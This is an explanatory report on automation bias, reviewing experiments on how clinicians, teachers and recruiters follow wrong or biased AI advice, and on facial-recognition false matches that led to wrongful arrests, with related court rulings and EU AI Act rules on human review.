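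In the UK, the woman would ask whether the employee's involvement was meaningful. If not, the bank could still lawfully have automated the refusal, but it would have to give her information, a chance to respond and a human review.

Suppose instead that the employee had spent half an hour on the applicant's payslips and bank statements, treated the score as one factor among several and still refused. Article 22 would probably not apply, so it would not entitle the applicant to a review by a second person. The false debt might still have influenced the employee. The applicant could ask for her data and have it corrected, but she would have a weaker claim to know how the score was calculated. Once Article 86 takes effect for the bank's system, it could fill part of that gap by requiring the bank to explain what the score contributed to the employee's decision.

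## How often people follow wrong or biased advice, and why

Experiments have produced very different estimates of how often people follow an AI system's advice. In one, people screening résumés chose the candidates that a biased system preferred about 90% of the time. In another, hiring and banking professionals followed their system only slightly more than half the time. The results vary partly because the tasks and participants differed, and partly because researchers have different ways of counting when someone has followed advice.

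### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every scan. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

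| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An inexperienced reader therefore got two or three of the 12 misleading cases right, while a very experienced reader got five or six. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that made a scan look more suspicious than it was, a mistake that can lead to unnecessary tests.

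These figures don't show how often radiologists defer to AI in a hospital. The researchers simulated the AI and made 30% of its suggestions wrong in the main set, far more than a hospital would be likely to tolerate. All the radiologists also had suggestions for every scan, so the table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the scans correctly on their own, right advice would have raised their score by 20 percentage points and wrong advice would have lowered it by 40, but the table shows only the combined gap of 60.

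AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study of a commercial AI system, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. But when the AI marked healthy tissue as suspicious, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, up from 21% alone, though practice may have helped because they always worked without the AI first.

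Another small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that false alarms did mislead people. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without its help and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each experience group supplied only 30 ratings per condition, so the percentages are imprecise. The mammogram and aneurysm studies both suggest that experience in the task protects people to some extent, but their results differ on whether missed findings or false alarms do more damage.

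### Errors people would have made anyway

Recording people's own answers first is one way to separate the mistakes an AI system causes from those they would have made anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used random assignment instead. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose illnesses the researchers had chosen because they were hard to diagnose. An assistant built on the language model GPT-4o listened to every consultation, and the researchers randomly decided whether the doctor could see its suggested diagnoses.

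When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Doctors who saw the suggestion would therefore probably have made most of these mistakes without it. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

The assistant also helped doctors reach the right diagnosis. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. However, at least one researcher is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and the doctors without it had no reference material to consult instead.

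In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people recruited online to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. Participants who thought the predictions came from an AI followed an average of 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones and 30.5 of the 40 right ones.

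Pearson and colleagues compare these results with the 67% accuracy of people who had no predictions. At that rate, people would have misjudged about 13 of the 40 faces. The wrong predictions therefore added about five errors, and the right ones prevented about four. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 66%, although the participants had followed many of the wrong predictions.

The table compares three of these studies on the cases where the system was wrong:

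| Study | Made the system's error with its advice | Made the same error without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real or computer-generated faces (Pearson and colleagues) | 45% | 33% | 12 points |
| Simulated consultations (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
| Cancers the AI missed (AuntMinnie) | 61% | 29% | 32 points |

The last column is a better guide to the harm from wrong advice. However, its figures are less certain than they look, because the baseline for the faces comes from an earlier study with different participants and the two medical studies were small.

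Knowing more about AI may not be enough to protect doctors from its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice was error-free for one group and contained serious planted errors for the other. About 70% of each group consulted it, and the group that received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. As in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, part of the gap may exist because good advice raised the other group's scores. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI recommendations than with no AI help.

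### Why people accept a wrong answer

#### Anchoring

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. People can also abandon a correct judgement they have already made, so showing the advice later does not fully solve the problem.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology, that showed radiologists an AI's rating either before or after their own reading. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the altered rating first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they saw it after their own reading, they switched from a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9%. The two figures measure slightly different things, because only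 readers who began with the right answer could abandon it. Still, so many reversals suggest that people don't follow wrong advice only because they see it first.

People who change their minds after seeing an AI's advice are not always deferring to it blindly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed a rating after seeing the AI's output. Some said the output showed them something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

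#### Less checking after a run of correct answers

The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues read faster as it went on, which could reflect growing complacency or simply practice.

In the study that Chen led, cameras tracked the readers' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second, compared with 0.47 when working alone. They also looked at each spot for slightly less time. Detection fell by 32 percentage points, and these changes are probably too small to explain all of that fall. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

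People can also check a system's advice less even when they don't trust the system much overall. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants in an online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI seemed confident, but generally gave its predictions too little weight. They attributed much of this to people's overconfidence in their own information. The same person can therefore rely too much on the system when it is confidently wrong and too little on its good advice in other cases.

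#### Rare errors

People are poor at staying alert for something that almost never happens. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish screening trial in which standard reading found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. If an AI system missed one in 10 of these cancers, a doctor who read 100 scans a day would come across a miss about once every 20 working days. Checking for missed cancers would almost always turn up nothing, and a doctor who overlooked one might not find out for years.

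Radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues saw a wrong suggestion on roughly one in three scans in the main set, so we can learn little from it about vigilance over months. Skitka's flying study came somewhat closer to testing this, because the aid failed to announce only six of 100 events, but each session was still short compared with a working year.

#### Time pressure

Accepting advice is often quicker than checking it. In Chen's study, readers took a median of 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more places, so a doctor with a long queue saves time whenever the AI marks nothing. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more when advice is harder to verify, which suggests that deference depends mainly on how much time people have compared with how long a proper check takes.

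But none of these experiments varied the deadline, so they don't show how much over-reliance is due to time pressure. Time pressure could even reduce reliance, because a rushed doctor who distrusts the system may ignore it and go with a first impression.

#### Sharing responsibility

Someone who overrides a system and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision alone, whereas someone who follows its advice can blame the system. Dratsch suggests in the RSNA press release that making users feel accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. It seems plausible that people follow advice to avoid blame, but this is hard to test because they may not admit to this motive or even recognise it. The best evidence comes from an experiment with teachers.

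### Teachers and unfair marks

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The work had five answers and came with a list of which ones were right. In one version, four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, so the proposed grade was too harsh. In the other, one was right and the fair grade was 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade, then asked what grade the teacher would give.

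When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. The raw averages differ by 14%, but Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 22% after adjusting for differences such as the teachers' subjects and where they worked. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

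Seeing a proposed grade influenced teachers more than its labelled source did. Even when they thought a colleague had proposed it, their final grades were off by nearly half of the original three-point error, although the list practically gave them the fair grade. Pearson and colleagues likewise found that people followed 16.7 of the 40 wrong predictions about faces when they thought the source was human, not significantly fewer than the 17.9 they followed from an AI. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a tendency to give too much weight to any suggested answer.

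Teachers corrected harsh marks less often when the marks were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence." Teachers' views of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect, and their views of its responsibility accounted for about 47%. The percentages overlap because the researchers analysed each factor separately. The second figure gives some support to the idea that people correct less when they can share responsibility with a machine.

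That support is limited, because the teachers answered these questions after choosing a grade and may have been justifying their choice. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which does not fit well with the explanation that they deferred to the AI because they thought it was more competent.

The label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who felt confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues caution that the differences between groups are uncertain. Pearson and colleagues similarly found that, among people who received AI predictions, those with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones. Skill at the task and enthusiasm for technology may affect over-reliance in opposite directions.

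### Biased recommendations about jobs and loans

Bias in a system's recommendations may be visible only across many cases, as in the Dutch benefits affair. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission used a three-stage experiment to test whether professionals correct such bias.

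1. They recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each added up numbers for five minutes, as a substitute for doing a job. Each also received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to give back, as a substitute for repaying a loan.
2. They trained AI models to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
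3. They asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times each. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One had no AI, one saw the fair AI's grades for each applicant, and one saw the generic AI's grades. The researchers told the group using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

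| Condition | Professionals | Effect on gender bias | Effect on nationality bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | They favoured women | They favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | The bias disappeared | The bias did not fall |
| Generic AI | 477 | They favoured men | They favoured Germans |

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so the warning did not make them more sceptical of it. They followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

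Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But the discriminatory AI turned a preference for women into a preference for men. A slight push can matter over many decisions. For example, if reviewers chose the favoured applicant in 55% of 1,000 pairs, they would make 550 choices one way and 450 the other. A low rate of agreement with a biased system therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have neutralised its bias.

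Taking nationality out of the model did not stop it from influencing the professionals' decisions. Before the experiment, Germans said they preferred German applicants, and Italians said they preferred Italians. These preferences affected their choices about as much in all three groups. In follow-up interviews and workshops, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

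#### The résumé experiment

People followed biased advice much more closely in the experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), where 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. According to Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, participants took tests of their explicit and implicit biases and picked the best set of candidates for one of 16 occupations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men.

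HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or their AI showed no racial preference. When the AI was moderately biased towards either group, their choices shifted in the same direction. Participants working with a severely biased AI chose its preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time, making their decisions only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

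Real AI systems can also be severely biased. *BiasLab* (2026) cites work by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models screening résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases. According to HRD, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they don't reject applicants without human review, so many rely on the kind of check that failed in this experiment.

But the candidates behind the 90% figure were equally qualified, so following the AI in any one case did not mean choosing a worse candidate, and a participant with no strong preference could reasonably use its advice to break the tie. In the European experiment, applicants differed in ways the professionals cared about, and the professionals earned money for good choices. These differences may explain much of the contrast between the two results. However, the experiments also differed in their participants, their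 displays and what participants were told about the AI, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered most.

Both results weaken the case for human review as a safeguard against discrimination. Reviewers may adopt the machine's bias when candidates are closely matched, and if they have firm preferences, they may resist its advice but introduce their own bias.

### A chatbot in working clinics

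Most of these experiments took place outside normal work. An exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in two hospitals in western China by Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026). Before seeing a specialist, some patients talked to a chatbot that took their medical history and wrote a report listing possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Others went straight to the specialist. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

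In their trial, Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors had adopted the chatbot's text, and found none that it had systematically changed what doctors wrote. A computer given only a doctor's notes did little better than guessing at whether the patient had used the chatbot. There were also no significant differences in the notes on medical history, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

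But this does not show that the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes. The chatbot's reports agreed with the doctors' notes on 66% of histories, 67% of diagnoses and 71% of test recommendations, and disagreed in only 3% to 6% of cases. In the rest, the doctor had written nothing to compare, so the two agreed more than 90% of the time when a comparison was possible. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion the doctor would have reached alone, the notes would look much the same whether or not the doctor had thought independently.

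The doctors read each report for an average of 15 seconds, and their consultations were 29% shorter than those with patients who had not used the chatbot. Of the 72 doctors who called it useful for their decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions. To detect over-reliance, the researchers would have had to identify the cases where the chatbot was wrong and compare what doctors did with and without its report.

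### From the laboratory to the workplace

Several things seem to affect the rate at which people follow wrong advice. Experience in the task lowers it, at least among people who read medical images. It seems to rise when people have little to check the advice against, as with the equally qualified job candidates. The direction of the error also matters, but not consistently, as the mammogram and aneurysm studies show. The display can matter too. In the study Pesapane led, adding heat maps to the AI's ratings roughly halved the rate.

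Laboratory studies could overstate or understate how often people over-rely on AI in real workplaces. Researchers often plant many errors, leave out information that a professional would normally have, and recruit people who will never meet anyone their decisions affect, all of which could exaggerate over-reliance. Other conditions could reduce it. Participants know they are being studied, frequent errors may make them more suspicious, and they don't have to stay alert through thousands of correct answers, as a radiologist does.

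Sánchez therefore treats such evidence, including the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, as a "signal" that needs further testing. The evidence shows that wrong advice can impair trained professionals' performance, but not how large or lasting the effect is in practice.

A field study could measure that effect more directly. In breast screening, for example, a hospital could do the following:

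1. Randomly choose whether the first doctor sees the AI's output before or only after recording a decision.
2. Let a second doctor see the output in every case, so that no patient loses the benefit of it.
3. Follow the women for long enough to find cancers that both the AI and the first doctor missed.
4. Compare the first doctors' recorded decisions in the cases that the AI got wrong.

The fourth step needs a very large study because cancers that the AI misses are rare. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses one in 10 of those cancers, a study of 400,000 women would include about 200 cancers that the AI missed, or 100 in each group. That would give roughly the usual 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference, such as doctors missing 40% of these cancers without the AI's output and 60% with it. The same chance of detecting a 10-point difference would require about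 1.6 million women. Planting errors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would answer a narrower question sooner.

Employers could measure the effect of biased advice, even without knowing who was the best candidate for each job, by randomly withholding the AI's recommendations for some vacancies. They could then compare how often recruiters chose similarly qualified people from each group with and without the recommendations. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuous monitoring of AI-assisted outcomes and suggests giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Without a randomised comparison, such monitoring could detect a biased outcome but not show whether it came from the recommendation, the recruiter or both.

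## Whether human checks stop false face matches from becoming arrests

In policing, a wrong suggestion can put an innocent person in jail, whereas accepting wrong advice harmed nobody in most of those experiments. Police forces that use facial recognition usually say that the software only suggests suspects and that people decide whom to arrest. In the United States, a detective, a judge and often a witness are involved before a match leads to an arrest. Any of them can stop a false match from leading to an arrest, but only if they have information that did not come from the match itself.

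### How a face search works

A passport gate compares a traveller's face with one photograph. Police with an unknown suspect need a one-to-many search, which compares one face with a whole database. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit over the arrest of a Florida man named Robert Dillon, describes the process. (The ACLU is the American Civil Liberties Union.)

1. An operator uploads a picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera.
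2. The software finds the face and converts its features into a template, a set of numbers.
3. It compares this template with the template of every face in the database and gives each comparison a similarity score.
4. It returns a ranked list of candidates, which can contain dozens or even hundreds of faces.

Some systems express the score as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000. It measures how close two templates are, so a "93% match" does not mean a 93% chance that police have found the culprit. That chance also depends on how many other people look similar and whether the culprit is in the database.

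Mugshots and driving licence photos usually show a well-lit face looking straight at the camera, whereas a security camera may catch a blurred face in shadow, turned to one side. The software still produces a template from a poor picture, but the template is less reliable.

### Why a top match is not an identification

Suppose a database holds 10 million faces, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. Each search checks all 10 million faces, so it will wrongly match about 10 innocent people (10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000). This happens even if the culprit is not in the database, in which case every candidate is wrong. If the culprit is there and is also matched, only one of about 11 candidates is the right person.

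Ranking candidates by score helps, because a true match will often score highest when the picture is good. But someone will top the list even if the culprit isn't on it, and it may not be possible to tell from the score alone whether that has happened.

The one-in-a-million rate is only an illustration, since real rates vary with the software, the threshold and the pictures. At a given rate, searching a larger database produces more false matches. Florida's police database, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so each search would produce about 38 false matches at the one-in-a-million rate.

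Police can reduce false matches by raising the threshold for a match, but they then miss more culprits. At a threshold that gives one false match per 100 million comparisons, a search of 10 million faces would produce a false match only about one time in ten. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that British forces lobbied to use lower thresholds on the national police database to get more possible matches, although they knew that these settings misidentified women and people of colour more often. The forces argued that this posed little risk because people would make the final decision about an arrest.

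The size of this bias depends on the software. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) cites a 2019 test of 189 algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found that Black and Asian people were misidentified up to 100 times as often as white men. The most accurate algorithms now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, but most algorithms still misidentify people with darker skin, women and the elderly more often. Even an algorithm with no such bias would return lookalikes, because it searches for similar faces.

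### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People may overestimate how well they can compare two strangers' faces because most can recognise a friend even in a bad photograph. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how accurately people check lists of candidates from a system that screens passport applications. Participants had to decide whether the person they were looking for was on the list, and they made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training, beat both groups by 20 percentage points.

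The ACLU puts the average error rate of professional examiners in simulated searches at about 30%. A detective without an examiner's training will probably do worse.

Experts do better when they have time and proper tools. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues gave people difficult pairs of photographs and asked how confident they were that each pair showed the same person. Each person's score was how often they rated a same-person pair higher than a different-person pair, so guessing would score 50%. The typical forensic examiner scored 93% and the typical student 68%. Scores varied widely within each group, so a forensic examiner is not necessarily good at the task.

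Knowing the software's answer can also change what people think they see. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were, sometimes after telling them that a computer or a person had already judged the pair to be the same or different. The earlier judgement shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, regardless of its stated source. Volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well, but they changed how much resemblance they required for a match. This is similar to anchoring on a suggested diagnosis or grade. A detective who hears "93% match" before comparing the pictures may accept a resemblance that would otherwise seem too weak.

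### Why a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

Detectives often show a witness a line-up of photographs containing the candidate and about five "fillers", people known to be innocent. If the witness picks a candidate who came from a face search, police appear to have two pieces of evidence, the match and the identification, but these may amount to only one.

A line-up can fail to catch a false face match because the search selects people who look like the culprit. Suppose a witness vaguely remembers the culprit and picks whichever of six photographs looks most like him. If police had found an innocent suspect through a mistyped car registration, the witness would have roughly a one-in-six chance of picking that suspect from a fair line-up, because car registrations have nothing to do with faces. But an innocent suspect found by a face search already resembles the culprit, and police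 choose the other five people to resemble the suspect, so they usually look less like the culprit than the suspect does. The witness will probably pick the innocent suspect, and may do so with great confidence.

A line-up after a face search can still help to clear a suspect, because a witness who says that none of the photographs shows the culprit gives police a good reason to drop the lead. A witness who picks the suspect adds much less evidence, because the software and the witness have both responded to the same resemblance.

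Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the ACLU, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups. In other cases, an officer compared the two pictures and thought they looked alike, but this check has the same weakness.

### From a 93% match to an arrest

Robert Dillon's case shows how a false match can get past several people. What follows comes mainly from the ACLU's side of the lawsuit.

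In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the security footage on a computer screen with a phone. The pictures were poor, and the man's face was turned away and partly in shadow. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent pictures from the footage to other police agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and told O'Connell that it had produced "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The ACLU alleges that the sergeant did not warn O'Connell about the picture quality or say how many other candidates the search had returned.

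Dillon, a crab fisherman, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. O'Connell phoned him that day. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the man.

In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. She had been working that night but had not seen everything that happened between the man and the girl. The police never showed the girl any photographs. Biometric Update reports that police said two witnesses identified Dillon, but the ACLU describes only one.

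O'Connell had other evidence, or could have looked for it:

| Evidence | Why it mattered | What O'Connell did, according to the ACLU |
|---|---|---|
| The manager said the culprit was a regular customer | This suggested somebody local | Left it out of the warrant application |
| Number plate readers had not recorded Dillon's two vehicles in the county over three days | This gave no support to the theory that he had made the trip | Requested the search, then left out the result |
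| Dillon's denial and his scar | Police could have looked for the scar in the footage | Left out the phone call and did not check the scar |
| Mobile ordering and payment records | These might have identified the customer | Never requested them |
| Footage of the customer's earlier visits | This might have shown the face more clearly | Never reviewed it |

A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife, and he spent a night in jail. He borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out on bond, then faced months of prosecution before the charges were dropped.

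O'Connell looked for evidence beyond the match. If the ACLU's account is right, he kept to the match even when the evidence pointed against it, which resembles the strong form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Ordinary stubbornness or misconduct could also explain it. The judge could not correct the mistake without the missing facts, and the application presented the line-up as if it confirmed the match.

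The police department's written policy would not have prevented this. It called results from the state database "strictly investigative leads" and told officers to make their own identification, but did not say what other evidence they needed.

### Other wrongful arrests

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft had picked him from a line-up after watching the shop's video. Police did not check where Williams was during the theft. They held him for about 30 hours, and Detroit later paid him $300,000.

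Yu and Wessler describe how police jailed Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, for six months over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator sent the culprit's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Police in one county learned that the name came from facial recognition but not who had run the search. Police in two others heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. None checked whether she had been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, and none investigated the name on a fraudulent cheque.

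Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Ratanpal (2026) of MPR News reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched for faces from fake identity cards that the suspects used. Police failed to check Lipps's alibi. *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error* (Gall, 2026) reports that her lawyer found bank records of purchases in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. Wessler told A&E that police also had the culprit's fingerprints and DNA. Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards, but a week later their chief admitted mistakes. Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million.

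The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search that led to Dillon, also arrested Jalil Richardson over the sale of a stolen car. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, his wife says officers told her the software had found an "85% match". The buyer of the car then picked him from a line-up. Richardson's timecards showed he had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away, but he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that another man, "Nick", was wrongfully arrested after the same office botched an investigation.

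Wilding reports that in January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, England, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. He had been working at the time and had never been to the town, but nobody had checked where he was that day. Police held him in a cell for 10 hours before questioning him. When he asked officers whether the man in the picture looked like him, they laughed at how little he did. Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had wrongly suspected him of something else in 2021. Thames Valley Police conceded that biased software might have contributed to the arrest, but said it was not racial profiling because officers had compared the pictures themselves.

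In each of these cases, police failed to establish whether the suspect had been anywhere near the crime. Checking a suspect's location is useful because looking like the culprit does not make someone more likely to have been in the right town.

Some of the people arrested after false matches resembled the culprit only in the face. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the culprit, and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for robbery and carjacking. A detective can notice these differences even though the search compares only faces.

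Lazzaro summarises a *Washington Post* investigation of eight wrongful arrests. In six of them, police never checked the suspect's alibi, and in five they failed to gather important evidence. They took no account of the suspect's physical features in three cases, and in two they disregarded evidence that conflicted with their theory. Some officers called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

### The Kentucky ruling

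Police jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss his lawsuit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

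The judge also saw "good reason" to believe that a court would not have issued the warrant if the detective, Ryan Kilmer, had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A detective therefore cannot always rely on a judge's signature if the application hid the weakness of the evidence.

The case is still at an early stage. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied only on the match, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge also refused, for now, to grant him qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer can raise this defence again once both sides have presented evidence. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but a district judge's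 ruling does not bind them.

The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. Dillon's warrant cited a witness as well as a face match, so a court that treated the line-up as independent evidence could distinguish his case from Osorio's.

### Detroit's stricter rules

Detroit has gone further than the Kentucky ruling by dealing with line-ups directly. Its 2019 policy already limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and barred officers from arresting anyone based only on a match. The policy did not prevent Woodruff's arrest in 2023, because a witness had also picked her from a line-up.

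Under the 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a line-up that followed it. They also need independent evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they can hold such a line-up. The settlement required an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to get a warrant. Indiana now has a similar ban on arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

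Biometric Update reports that Detroit police made 136 face searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, and all nine were for Black men, so concerns about who bears the risk remained under the narrower policy.

Yu and Wessler list no wrongful arrest from a Detroit face search after Woodruff's, but this is weak evidence that the new rules improved officers' checking. Woodruff's was one known wrongful arrest in a year with 100 searches. If the risk had stayed at 1% per search, there would still have been about a 69% chance of no wrongful arrests from the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 (0.99^37). The rules may have protected people mainly by discouraging searches, which may also have deprived police of some useful leads, though the search counts cannot show how many.

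### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act bars organisations from acting on an identification from a high-risk remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country can therefore exempt its police, whose mistakes can lead to arrest. For most new systems, the requirement will not apply until 2 December 2027.

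A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 3 of the 10 innocent candidates in the earlier example. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about one of the 10 (0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.9). If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, they will still confirm three. Real pairs probably fall in between, because the same resemblance can fool both. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging several examiners' separate judgements substantially improved accuracy, which supports the requirement to verify separately. But neither reviewer can tell from the pictures whether the suspect has an alibi, such as having been at work 400 miles away.

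Article 26 adds a different safeguard for searches of recorded images. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. As in Kentucky, the safeguard's effect will largely depend on whether courts accept a visual comparison as something more than that output.

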